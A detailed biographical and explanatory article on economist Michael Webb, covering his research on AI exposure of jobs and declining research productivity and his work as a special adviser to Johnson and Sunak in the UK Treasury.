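# Michael Webb: economist of AI and work, and adviser in the UK government

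## Who is Michael Webb, and how did he come to study AI?

Michael Webb is a British economist who works on artificial intelligence, jobs and economic growth. He earned a PhD at Stanford University, spent several years as a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and advised the UK government between 2020 and 2022, including as a senior aide to Rishi Sunak. His best-known papers are a solo one measuring which jobs AI can affect and a joint one, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", on whether researchers are becoming less productive. After leaving government he started Quantum Leap, an organisation that aims to help people acquire expertise faster. He is a different person from two namesakes in neighbouring fields, Michael Webb of Jisc, the British education-technology body, who writes on AI in education, and Mike Webb of Waikato in New Zealand.

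The central term in Webb's work is exposure, the degree to which a technology can do a job's tasks. A large language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, is an AI system that learns from text and answers in text.

An exposed job may shrink or disappear, but it may also grow if the work gets cheaper and customers want more of it, so exposure is not a forecast of job losses. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured exposure by comparing the text of patents with job descriptions. To predict wages from this measure, he also had to assume that AI would replace labour in the long run as software and robots had done.

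### Before Stanford

Few details of Webb's early career are dated. The fullest summary comes from an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. In *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues (2023) say that he studied at Balliol College, Oxford, and at MIT before he went to Stanford. They add that "at various points" he held an organ scholarship, conducted choirs, did epidemiology research at Harvard, and covered the war in Afghanistan for The Economist.

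That wording doesn't show whether the Harvard or the Economist work came first, or whether either came before the PhD. The only clue to when Webb took his first degree is his mention in the interview of an essay title he had to answer as an undergraduate "a decade ago", which would put him at university in roughly the early 2010s.

### The turn to AI in 2014

Webb says he encountered AI through people he knew before he studied it. He told Rodriguez and colleagues in 2023 that for more than ten years he had been spending time with people who thought the end was near, or at least that something very big was about to happen. At the start of his PhD in 2014, he decided that AI was "the most important question that people could possibly be thinking about" and redirected all his research towards it.

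Documents from 2015 support Webb's account of the timing, though people often tidy up their motives when they look back nine years. In April 2015 he talked to Holden Karnofsky, then managing director of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was looking into the economic effects of automation. *A conversation with Michael Webb, April 3, 2015* (2015), Open Philanthropy's notes of the meeting, describes him as a PhD candidate and a research associate at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London institute that analyses taxes and public spending. Open Philanthropy compiled the notes, so the phrasing is not necessarily his.

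Webb was already fairly sure that machines could, in principle, come to do almost anything. He wanted to know who would adopt them and who could refuse. His main example was the British supermarket. The number of retail cashiers in the UK had fallen by more than half between 2007 and 2014, mostly, he thought, because of self-checkout machines. Cashiers had no union to organise resistance, and they changed jobs so often that a shop could put in a machine when somebody left. Algorithms could in principle take over much of medical diagnosis, and some systems could already draft a legal brief as well as a person, but doctors and lawyers regulate their own professions and might decide not to allow it. He thought unions could help workers resist machines, but that the higher wages they win also give firms a stronger reason to replace those workers.

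Some of his guesses from that conversation have proved more accurate than others. He thought that manual dexterity was the main obstacle to wider use of robots and that engineers might overcome it "very soon". He also thought fast food had an unusually strong incentive to automate, because a few large employers pay a lot of people to do a small number of different jobs. Eight years later he told Rodriguez and colleagues that McDonald's had been trying to automate for a long time and still had people working at the grill and the till. He had warned Open Philanthropy about this kind of forecasting, but his examples were predictions that had underestimated computers, such as claims that they would not master chess or drive cars.

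According to the notes, he also thought it was "not at all obvious" that society would gain from faster automation in the short or medium term, given the jobs that people might lose. He cited Carlota Perez of the London School of Economics, who has argued that a few decades of unemployment and dislocation typically follow a major technological revolution. New jobs at a similar skill level eventually appear, but often too late for the people who lost the old ones. His advice to a philanthropist was to fund research on whether faster automation would benefit society before funding more automation.

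### "Optimal Transition to the AI Economy"

Webb soon had a grant to work on a version of the question himself. In the first half of 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies, called for research proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes the call as the first wave of a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded, and Open Philanthropy added its own grant. Most of the money went to AI safety research, but the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also lists a study by Webb on "how to keep the economic impacts of AI beneficial".

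Webb's grant was less than half the average for its round. The grant record, Future of Life Institute's *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy* (2023), lists him as primary investigator and the recommended amount as $76,318. According to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, 37 researchers shared $6.5 million, or about $176,000 each.

The project summary describes a conflict between sharing the gains from automation and producing them. It starts from the claim that technological progress depends on human effort, and that people generally make less effort the more heavily the state taxes it. As machines take over more of the work, less skilled people may need more support to keep up their living standards. Some may find no work at all, and eventually the unemployed could be the majority. The shrinking group of people who are still productive have to pay for this support through higher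 taxes, so they make less effort and progress slows.

The summary has no equations, but a simple balanced budget gives a feel for the size of the problem. Suppose that a share *u* of the population has no work and receives support *b* per person, while everybody else earns a wage *w* and pays tax on it at rate *t*. Revenue covers the support when

*t* × *w* × (1 − *u*) = *b* × *u*, which gives *t* = (*b*/*w*) × *u*/(1 − *u*).

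If support is worth 30% of a wage, the tax rate has to be about 3% when a tenth of people are out of work, 30% when half are, and 70% when seven in ten are. The rate rises faster than unemployment because each person who loses a job adds to the bill and stops paying towards it.

The same formula also suggests why the outcome isn't fixed. If automation doubles the wage of those still in work while support per person stays the same, the tax rate needed at 50% unemployment drops from 30% to 15%. Much therefore depends on whether productivity grows faster than the number of people who need help, and on whether support has to keep pace with wages. Webb wrote that there was a conflict "at first glance", but he thought that some paths of taxes and subsidies might avoid it and leave people much better off a few decades later. The project was meant to find the best path, which is harder than finding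 the best tax rate because heavy taxes early on help the people whom machines displace first but slow the growth that would pay for everyone displaced later.

The premise about effort seems the most open to doubt. If machines came to do much of the research, taxing people would slow it less, and the conflict would ease. It would also ease if governments could raise the money from the machines' owners without discouraging investment too much. The two-paragraph summary addresses neither possibility, though a full paper would have had to.

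No such paper seems to have appeared. The grant record lists no publications, and a search for the project's title finds only the institute's own pages. Webb may have used some of the ideas elsewhere under another title, but his known work from the following years is on other subjects. *In Conversation With Michael Webb*, a speaker's note from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, mentions two recent projects, one on automation and the labour market and the other on the productivity of researchers, neither of which is about optimal taxation. He appears to have moved from asking what governments should do about automation to asking which jobs it would affect.

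Webb was also teaching about AI. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Webb*, lists two of his courses, "Long-Term thinking about AI" and "Automation and AI", at the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a summer school for talented secondary-school students. The Future of Life Institute, which recommended Webb's own grant, also recommended $88,050 for SPARC.

### DeepMind and the Foucault essay

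Webb describes his time at DeepMind as part of the change of direction he made in 2014. He has given no start or end date, but he was there in 2017, and his 2019 paper still lists a Stanford address, so the job seems to have overlapped with his doctorate. He says he did "a bunch of different things" there. He has talked most about an exercise in forecasting what AI would be able to do at different points, but he has told only one story from it because it is confidential.

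The researchers were discussing capabilities that AI might one day have, and Webb wanted a benchmark for a hard intellectual task. He chose an undergraduate-level essay on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, because writing one had been the hardest week of his own degree. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that everyone he asked agreed no algorithm would manage this for a very long time, "say the 2040s". When he later got access to a GPT-3 model, the first thing he typed in was his old essay title. The result was "pretty passable" and met his own standard for a decent undergraduate essay.

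His dates for this don't quite fit together. He places the test in "2020, 2021" and names the model, a little uncertainly, as text-davinci-003. Techzine's *OpenAI releases new GPT-3 generative text model* dates the original GPT-3 to May 2020, but text-davinci-003 came later. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, discussing the new model on 28 November 2022. So either Webb used an earlier version of GPT-3 and misremembered its name, or he ran the test at least a year later than he thought. A few sentences later he talks about the speed of progress "between 2017 and 2022", which fits the later date slightly better but doesn't settle the matter. The forecast was badly wrong in either case, since his colleagues had expected the advance to take more than twenty years and it took between three and about five.

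The story may not be strong evidence. He was recalling, six years later, what colleagues had said in a confidential exercise, and nobody outside it can check how many people he asked or how he phrased the question. The test was a single essay, marked by the person who had set it.

In a survey published the same year, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked many machine learning researchers when AI would outperform humans at various activities. The respondents expected this by 2026 for high-school essays and by 2049 for a bestselling book. An undergraduate essay on a difficult philosopher presumably falls in between, so an answer in the 2040s would not have been odd at the time, though it does look rather cautious. The researchers were asked when AI would do better than people, while Webb was asking only for a decent piece of student work, and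 he remembers his colleagues as among the more optimistic people in the field.

Webb concluded from this that his judgement could be very wrong, and in the direction of expecting too little too late. He found it harder to decide how to correct for this. He could assume that the pace of 2017 to 2022, which was faster than he had expected, would continue. Or he could decide that he and his colleagues had made the worse mistake of drawing a straight line through progress that was speeding up, in which case a new straight line would soon be too low as well and the forecast should include further acceleration. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that the answer was probably "somewhere in the middle", since progress might also slow a little. In August 2023 he thought it pretty likely that AI would improve over the next year or two by at least as much as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

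## What did he research at Stanford, and with whom?

Webb finished his PhD in 2020 with a dissertation of three papers, *Essays in the economics of artificial intelligence*. Nick Bloom supervised it, and Matthew Gentzkow, Peter Klenow and Luigi Pistaferri were also advisers. Webb was the sole author of the chapter on exposure. He wrote a chapter on high-tech patents with Bloom, Nick Short and Josh Lerner. He wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" with Bloom, Chad Jones of Stanford's business school and John Van Reenen, then at MIT.

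The Future of Life Institute's money helped fund the exposure paper, not the one on taxes. In the May 2019 version, Webb thanks the institute for support under its first grant programme, presumably through the grant he had won for "Optimal Transition to the AI Economy".

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Many models of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage rate. If so, a government that permanently pays for more researchers gets permanently faster growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested the assumption. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2020. They start from an identity:

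growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

Nobody observes research productivity directly, so the four economists calculated it by dividing growth by research effort. They measured effort as spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This puts laboratories and equipment into the same unit as people. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, as long as they earn less.

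Their best example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is a growth rate of about 35% a year, and it stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period the effective number of researchers working on chips rose by a factor of 18. Set the 1971 number at 1, and research productivity was 35/1 = 35 at the start and 35/18 ≈ 1.9 at the end, or one eighteenth of its old level. The yearly rate of decline *r* over those 43 years follows from

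e^(−43*r*) = 1/18, which gives *r* = ln(18)/43 ≈ 0.067.

The paper's figure is a decline of 6.8% a year, because the unrounded factor is slightly more than 18. At that rate, research productivity halves about every ten years.

The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted as research on Moore's Law. By 2014 Intel did much more than shrink transistors, and companies such as Samsung and IBM always had. When Bloom and his co-authors counted only the part of each firm's spending that matched its share of semiconductor patents, the fall was a factor of 8. A broader count gave a factor of 26. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, but even the smallest estimate is a fall of nearly 5% a year.

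Crops follow a similar pattern. Yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay that disputes the paper's conclusion, cites these figures from it. Bloom and his co-authors estimated that research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5% a year, and found similar rates of decline for research on cancer and heart disease.

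For the US economy as a whole, they measured the output of research by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more labour and capital. Since the 1930s research effort had risen by a factor of 23, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in research effort, and slower productivity growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8 (41/23).

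Jones had made this point about the whole economy in 1995. Other economists answered that a bigger economy makes more kinds of product, so the additional researchers might be spread over additional products, with as many working on each product as before. Research productivity could then be constant for every product even though the national figures seemed to show a collapse. That argument doesn't apply within a single product line, such as chips or corn, and Bloom and colleagues still found a steep decline there. They also found a decline in more than 85% of the firms in a sample of company accounts, though they considered those data worse than the case studies.

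### Ideas or markets?

Asterisk accepts these numbers but disputes the paper's title. Better seeds raise yields only if farmers buy them. If farmers don't hear of a laboratory's excellent new varieties, or find them too risky, yields stagnate, and this appears in the calculation as a shortage of ideas. Any problem between the invention and the harvest therefore lowers measured "research productivity".

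The essay's main evidence is a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. The average US firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending was 50% higher than in 1977. The data are too noisy to be sure of that increase, but they show no sign of a large fall. Patents can become more trivial, so Fort and colleagues also looked at breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Firms were getting three times as many of these per dollar of R&D. But the stock market's valuation of the average patent had fallen. Asterisk combines this with evidence that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones, and concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas.

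The objection is serious and may be largely right for the economy as a whole, but it is much weaker for chips. The number of transistors on a new chip is an engineering result, and it doesn't depend on whether the best firms win market share in the way national productivity does. Poor markets could still make chip research less efficient, but they would have to account for a fall by a factor of 18, or at least 8.

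Patents are also an odd unit for ideas, because ten patents that each improve a product by 1% count for more than one that doubles its performance. The breakthrough measure helps, but it captures a patent's influence on later patents rather than the size of the improvement. The answer also depends on the denominator. In a dissertation chapter with Short, Bloom and Lerner, Webb reports that patents per inventor have fallen almost continuously in every technological field they studied, except for large increases in software and semiconductors in the late 1990s. The two results could both be correct, because one divides by people and the other by dollars. An average over firms can also rise while the ratio for total spending falls, if the biggest spenders are doing worse.

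Part of the dispute is about the word "idea". Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant exponential growth. They call this a convenient definition and say a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Fort's results don't contradict the paper under that title, but they offer a different reason for the same fact. The reason matters for policy because more money for science would do little to fix a market that keeps good products out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find* partly agrees, saying that part of the fall may come from R&D that only defends market share, such as "me too" drugs that are slightly better than existing ones.

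Another complaint is that research output shouldn't be measured as percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 version, asks "why should that be the benchmark?" Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If research output means transistors added, output per researcher rose more than 160,000-fold, whereas by the paper's measure it fell to one eighteenth. Percentages are still sensible for the paper's purpose, which was to test models that predict constant percentage growth, but they are less obviously right for judging whether scientists have become worse at making discoveries.

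In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy reviewed the intense debate for the OECD and found "considerable consensus about what the data show": measured in a particular way, constant research effort doesn't produce constant progress. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, points out that this needn't mean stagnation, because research effort can keep growing. MIT Sloan Management Review says research productivity in the US falls by 5.3% a year, so effort has to double every 13 years just to hold growth per person steady.

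### How Webb measured exposure to AI

In the exposure paper, Webb used patents for a different purpose, to find out what inventors were trying to get machines to do. Few firms had adopted AI in 2019, so he couldn't yet observe its effects on workers. Earlier studies had mostly relied on experts to judge which jobs were at risk, but Webb wanted a method that would work the same way for any technology, including older ones whose effects were already known.

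He first identified AI patents by searching titles and abstracts for keywords such as "neural network". A program then extracted verbs and their direct objects from each patent's title, so that "Method for diagnosing diseases" became (diagnose, disease). He extracted pairs only from titles because they tend to state what an invention is for, while the rest of a patent is full of technical detail. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* reports 16,400 patents and 8,000 pairs.

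The program then did the same with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in each occupation. Most occupations yielded 20 to 40 pairs. Each pair's score was the share of all AI patent pairs that were similar to it. An occupation's exposure was the average of its pairs' scores, with more weight on its more important tasks.

Webb's own illustration is a doctor. One of the doctor's tasks is "Interpret tests to diagnose patient's condition", which contains (interpret, test) and (diagnose, condition). If pairs like the second make up 0.1% of those in AI patents, it scores 0.001. To finish the calculation, suppose that (interpret, test) scores 0.0004 and that the doctor has just one other task, advising patients, which never appears in AI patents and is half as important. The doctor's exposure is then

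(2 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.0004 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.00056.

The number means little until every occupation has one and Webb can rank them. The example also shows that a job can be quite exposed because of one task, even if AI doesn't affect another.

The three technologies turned out to affect different parts of the pay scale. Robot patents are about cleaning surfaces, welding parts and moving workpieces, and low-paid jobs were the most exposed to robots. Software patents are about recording, storing and reproducing information, which is closer to the work of middle-paid clerks. AI patents are about recognising, predicting and detecting things, and well-paid jobs were the most exposed to AI. Jobs that need strong interpersonal skills had little exposure to any of the three. Men were much more exposed than women to all of them.

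### From exposure to a forecast

In the May 2019 version, Webb checked the method by comparing its results with a well-known study of software and jobs by Autor, Levy and Murnane, and with a detailed study by Remus and Levy of what AI might do to lawyers' work. His measure reproduced their main findings from patent titles and job descriptions alone. This is good evidence that the word pairs pick up something real about tasks, but it isn't evidence about wages.

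To forecast AI's effect on wages, Webb first studied the effects of robots and software. In the later version, which became a chapter of the dissertation, he scored occupations for their exposure to these technologies and found that employment and wages had both declined in the highly exposed ones. He then applied the relationship he had estimated to the AI scores. From this he forecast that AI would reduce 90:10 wage inequality, the gap between somebody near the top of the pay scale and somebody near the bottom, and leave the top 1% unaffected.

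The forecast is that wages will move closer together, because the most exposed people are well paid and exposure is assumed to lower wages. For example, if one worker earns four times as much as another and AI cuts only the higher wage by 10%, the ratio drops from 4 to 3.6.

The forecast therefore depends on AI replacing labour in exposed jobs over the long run, as the earlier technologies did. Robots took over welding, but a system that reads scans could leave a doctor with more patients and better pay. Webb's scores can't distinguish these outcomes, because (diagnose, condition) gets the same score whether the machine makes the diagnosis or helps the doctor make it. Two successful historical tests make the assumption reasonable, but they don't show that it holds for the non-routine work that, in Webb's account, separates AI from software.

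### What patents miss

Webb acknowledged several limits of his measure. It doesn't record whether anyone adopts a technology. It misses indirect effects, such as the car's effect on horse breeders, and it can't count tasks that don't exist yet.

He discussed other problems less. A company may patent an invention that never works, or keep one that does work secret. The number of patents also reflects where firms expect to make money, so a task can score highly because many companies are attempting it rather than because machines are good at it. His chapter with Short, Bloom and Lerner, which circulated in 2018 as *Some Facts of High-Tech Patenting*, shows that large US technology firms such as IBM, Microsoft and Google, along with Japanese multinationals such as Sony and Canon, hold most of the patents in software, cloud computing and AI. Neural-network patents had an earlier boom in the 1990s,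 which the recent one had only just overtaken, so a search for "neural network" may bring up some old ideas of what the technology was for.

The paper's age is probably its most serious limit now. The May 2019 version used an October 2017 release of the patent data, and Webb used "AI" to mean systems that learn from labelled examples or by trial and error. He reasoned that such systems would struggle where data were scarce or success was hard to measure, for example in writing a corporate strategy. Large language models learn from general text and can draft a strategy without a special dataset of strategies.

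For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues also used O*NET, but had people and GPT-4 judge whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. Webb had used patents instead of such judgements. Both measures rank white-collar work among the most exposed to AI, but they can differ a lot on individual jobs. A job that consists mainly of writing should score highly on Eloundou's measure but may not on Webb's. Using Eloundou's data, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that AI could do 90 to 99% of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment, but all of it in only about 1% of jobs.

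### What later studies found

Newer data support the pay pattern better than they support the assumption behind the forecast. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, measured exposure from data on actual AI use, and also found that workers in well-paid jobs that need a lot of education are more likely to encounter AI. But more exposure went with slightly higher wages, which may have more to do with who uses AI than with how it affects their pay.

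Albanesi et al. (2024) compared several countries and found that exposed occupations had, on average, gained a larger share of employment, especially those with more young and skilled workers, but found little connection with relative wages. The employment result is the opposite of what Webb found for robots and software in his historical tests, though a few years of gains for exposed workers don't necessarily disprove a long-run forecast.

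The best support for Webb on wages comes from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*. In US data, going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure to generative AI was associated with a 4.9% fall in wages and a fall of almost 11% in starting wages. They detected no change in employment. If AI were simply replacing people, jobs should disappear too, so either employment is slower to respond or something else is pushing wages down. Exposed workers also changed jobs less often, which might weaken their bargaining position.

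Liu et al. (2025) use a different method and reach a forecast close to Webb's. They found that past technologies had consistently raised demand for better-paid and better-educated occupations, and their model predicts that AI will reverse this and favour lower-paid ones. It also predicts that AI will favour occupations with more men in them, whereas Webb found that men's jobs were much more exposed than women's.

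## What was his job in government?

Webb became a special adviser in the UK government in 2020, the year he finished his PhD. Special advisers are temporary civil servants whom ministers choose. Permanent civil servants must be politically impartial, so ministers appoint special advisers when they want political advice or an outside expert of their own. There were 102 special advisers in March 2020, in a civil service of more than 456,000 people, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2020*.

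Special advisers have almost no formal power, so their influence comes from access to ministers. Durrant, Blacklaws and Zodgekar, in *Special advisers and the Johnson government*, distinguish advisers who deal mainly with journalists from those who deal mainly with policy. A policy adviser reads what officials send the minister, develops ideas and negotiates with other departments. The law doesn't let any adviser authorise public spending, manage civil servants or exercise executive powers, so Webb could not have set a budget or changed a visa rule himself. The job also ends automatically when the minister leaves office.

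### Why No 10 and the Treasury shared a team

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who runs the Treasury, normally has separate advisers from the Prime Minister. In a reshuffle on 13 February 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told his Chancellor, Sajid Javid, that he could stay only if he dismissed all his advisers and accepted a team shared with No 10. Javid resigned, and Rishi Sunak, his deputy at the Treasury, took the job on those terms the same day. The shared team became the joint economic unit.

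The two sides had already fallen out over advisers. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had dismissed Sonia Khan, one of Javid's advisers, which Durrant and colleagues call "a low point". After Javid left, almost all of the Chancellor's advisers changed. The Treasury's return for the first quarter of 2020, *Meetings attended by HMT special advisers* (2020), lists five of Javid's advisers and six new ones. None of the five was still on the return for July to September.

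Durrant and colleagues thought that closer control from No 10 had made advisers across government work better as a team and get more done, but that it left less room for debate and could deprive ministers of a source of advice they trusted. That risk seems especially serious at the Treasury, because part of a Chancellor's job is to tell the Prime Minister when something costs too much. Advisers who work for both can settle such arguments early, but they may find it harder to take the Chancellor's side.

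The joint unit doesn't seem to have ended the arguments. James Phillips, Johnson's science and technology adviser from 2020, said in Statecraft's interview *How to Build the British ARPA* that he saw little friction between the best advisers and the best officials, and more between No 10 and the Treasury.

### Was Webb an adviser in 10 Downing Street?

Webb advised the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, but only as a member of a joint unit that also served the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak. The Cabinet Office's list of advisers in post on 15 December 2020 includes him in a team of seven under both men. Johnson's own No 10 advisers, such as Phillips, are in a separate and much longer list. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2021* (2021) lists Webb in the same unit on 30 June 2021. "Adviser to the Prime Minister and the Chancellor" is therefore accurate, while "adviser in 10 Downing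 Street" leaves out the Treasury, the source of most of the evidence about his work.

Webb was senior. Both lists put him in the highest of four pay bands, with a salary of £110,000 to £114,999. The Cabinet Office sets the band by the level and scope of a job's responsibilities, so it is fairly good evidence of rank. In December 2020 the band had 13 people in it. Eleven worked for Johnson alone, and the other two, Webb and Liam Booth-Smith, worked in the joint unit. Webb's salary is less informative, because six others in the band were in the same £5,000 bracket.

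His start date is less certain than his rank. He is missing from the Treasury's return for January to March 2020. The Cabinet Office's *Number 10 and HM Treasury special advisers' gifts, April to June 2020* (2020) names only one adviser, who had received wine, and gives a single "nil return" for everyone else, so it doesn't show whether Webb had started. The first return to name him is *Meetings attended by HMT special advisers* for July to September 2020. He therefore probably started between April and September.

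The end date, June 2022, is much clearer. He appears as "Mike Webb" in *Treasury special advisers meetings, April to June 2022* (2022), but not in the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2022* (2022), which lists the advisers in post on 30 June. The official notice of his departure, *Webb, Michael* (2023), confirms that he left that month. It comes from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted the jobs that ministers and advisers took after government. The notice still gives his post as the joint unit, although by the end of June the Cabinet Office had dropped the unit's heading and listed his former colleagues under Sunak alone.

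No record shows Webb working for Sunak as Prime Minister. Webb had already left when Sunak resigned as Chancellor in July 2022, and Sunak became Prime Minister that October. Several people from the joint unit, including Booth-Smith, went with him to No 10, and the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2023* (2023) lists them as advisers there on 31 March 2023. Webb is not listed in that report or in the *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2024* (2024). Each list covers a single day, so in theory he could have returned for a few months between them, but the committee's notice from September 2023 mentions no second post.

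The confusion is understandable because Sunak was Prime Minister in August 2023, when Rodriguez and colleagues introduced Webb as having "most recently served as a senior aide to Rishi Sunak". A listener could reasonably assume that Webb had worked for him in that role.

### What he worked on

According to the same introduction, which has the fullest list of his responsibilities, Webb's brief covered AI, the science budget, higher education, start-ups and venture capital, setting up ARIA, talent visas, the economic response to COVID and "many other policy areas". The list probably came from Webb himself. It is plausible for a senior Treasury adviser, but it doesn't show that he shaped any particular decision. The Cabinet Office's lists give advisers' names and pay but not their subjects, so they can't confirm his brief. Durrant and colleagues had recommended publishing each adviser's remit.

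The best official evidence of Webb's work in government is the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2023). Webb wanted to start a university and had to ask the committee for advice, so it asked the Treasury what he had done there. The Treasury replied that he was involved in "some policy development processes" on student finance reform and on R&D spending. These match two subjects on the podcast's list, higher education and the science budget.

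The Department for Education was more specific. It told the Treasury that Webb "seems to have helped" with the Treasury's negotiating position in early 2022, before departments agreed on changes to student finance. The government announced those changes in February 2022. For students in England starting from September 2023, it lowered the salary at which they begin to repay their loans from £27,295 to £25,000, and extended the repayment period from 30 years to 40. It also cut the interest rate. Graduates repay 9% of what they earn above the threshold, so somebody earning £30,000 would pay

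9% × (£30,000 − £25,000) = £450 a year, instead of 9% × (£30,000 − £27,295) ≈ £243.

The Treasury had an interest in this because the state covers whatever graduates don't repay. The evidence shows only that Webb helped with the Treasury's side of the negotiation. It doesn't show which of these changes, if any, he favoured.

He was asking to enter a sector whose rules he might have influenced, so he had a reason to play down his role. He told the committee that he had no involvement with the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England. The two departments had less reason to play down his role, and neither objected to his plan.

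There is little else about him in official records. The Treasury's returns list no meetings for him, but the meetings data cover only senior media figures, according to the note to the Cabinet Office's *special advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings, April to June 2020*. His colleague Nerissa Chesterfield, by contrast, met the political editors of the Financial Times and The Times in late 2021. Webb evidently worked on policy rather than on the press. The Treasury told the Advisory Committee that he did occasionally meet people from the education sector.

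The hospitality he accepted fits that too. *Hospitality received by HMT special advisers* (2021) lists a two-night stay in June 2021 at the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts policy conferences. The next quarter's return, *Hospitality received by HMT special advisers*, adds a second stay there and a conference lunch at Harwell Campus, a science park in Oxfordshire. Several of his colleagues accepted tickets to football, tennis and cricket.

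The podcast introduction is the only evidence that Webb worked on COVID or AI. Sunak announced the furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of people who couldn't work, in March 2020, so Webb almost certainly had no part in designing it. He was in post by that autumn, when Sunak announced a less generous replacement and then dropped it as the country went back into lockdown. He was also in post when the government published its ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021. The Treasury didn't mention either subject to the Advisory Committee, but it was answering a question about a university and had no reason to list everything he did.

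### The science budget

In the March 2020 Budget, Sunak promised to raise public spending on R&D to £22 billion a year by 2024–25. The promise came before the earliest evidence of Webb at the Treasury, so it probably didn't come from his research on innovation, which found that it takes more and more researchers to keep growth steady. It also had a political origin. Phillips told Statecraft that Cummings had made doubling the science budget one of his four conditions for joining Johnson's government in 2019.

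The government revised the promise while Webb was there. In the October 2021 Spending Review, Sunak set R&D spending at £20 billion for 2024–25 and delayed the £22 billion target to 2026–27. This was still a large increase from about £15 billion in 2021–22, but less than he had promised. The Treasury said that Webb worked on R&D spending, so he probably had some part in the discussions, but it did not indicate whether he argued for the larger figure or helped to justify the delay.

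He also seems to have worked on a British replacement for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The UK had agreed to join the programme after Brexit, but a wider dispute with the EU delayed this, and the government began to plan an alternative. The Advisory Committee considered whether Webb's knowledge of the plan could give his university an unfair advantage. It decided the risk was small because officials were still changing the plan after he left. The UK joined Horizon Europe in January 2024 and never launched the full replacement.

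### ARIA

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public body that funds high-risk research. It is modelled on ARPA, the American agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. A British version was another of Cummings's conditions in 2019, according to Phillips, and it went into the Conservative manifesto that year. The March 2020 Budget set aside at least £800 million for it. The government announced ARIA's name in February 2021, Parliament passed the law creating it a year later, and the agency was formally established in January 2023.

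The original promise and the money therefore came before Webb, but much of the design work happened while he was in post. Phillips, who arrived in April 2020 a few months after his own PhD, says he met twice a week in the Cabinet Room with Cummings, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, the head of UK Research and Innovation (the main public funder of research) and officials from around Whitehall. He says they studied the legal set-up of other agencies and looked for rules to remove or add. When somebody objected that the plan was risky, they replied that the manifesto had promised "high-risk, high-reward" research.

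During the pandemic, Phillips had spent months trying to persuade officials that quick COVID tests were worth using even if they were less accurate than laboratory ones. The group used this as a test case, asking whether ARIA, in the same position, could buy the tests, bring in the right experts and run a trial without waiting for permission.

The resulting agency, ARIA, is unusually free of government control. A new public body normally needs a business case that sets out in detail, years ahead, what it will do. ARIA's was "essentially" empty, Phillips says, because the group wanted to appoint good leaders first and let them choose the programmes. Its board and chair, rather than Whitehall, are mainly responsible for its money. A minister can close the agency after ten years without a new law. The Labour Party wanted ARIA to have a specific mission, but Phillips thought this would defeat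 the purpose, because if ministers already knew the mission, they could give it to UK Research and Innovation.

The Treasury would normally resist an arrangement like this, since it approves spending and expects to know what the money is for. Phillips clearly saw the Treasury as a threat, and in Research Professional News' *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury ‘meddling’*, he warns that micromanagement by government could cause ARIA trouble later. ARIA's chief executive later told a UK parliamentary committee that former colleagues from the American agency had also doubted whether ARIA would really be independent.

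As a senior adviser to both the Chancellor and the Prime Minister, Webb was well placed to persuade the Treasury to support ARIA, and his brief on "setting up ARIA" may have meant this. But Phillips doesn't name Webb or any other Treasury adviser, and the Treasury didn't mention ARIA to the Advisory Committee. What Webb and the Treasury's other advisers did on the agency remains unknown.

### Talent visas

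The government also made it easier for scientists and other highly skilled people to move to the UK. In February 2020, again before Webb arrived, it opened the Global Talent visa, which has no cap on numbers. In the March 2021 Budget, Sunak announced a new route for highly skilled people that wouldn't require a sponsor, and a faster one for people with job offers from rapidly growing companies.

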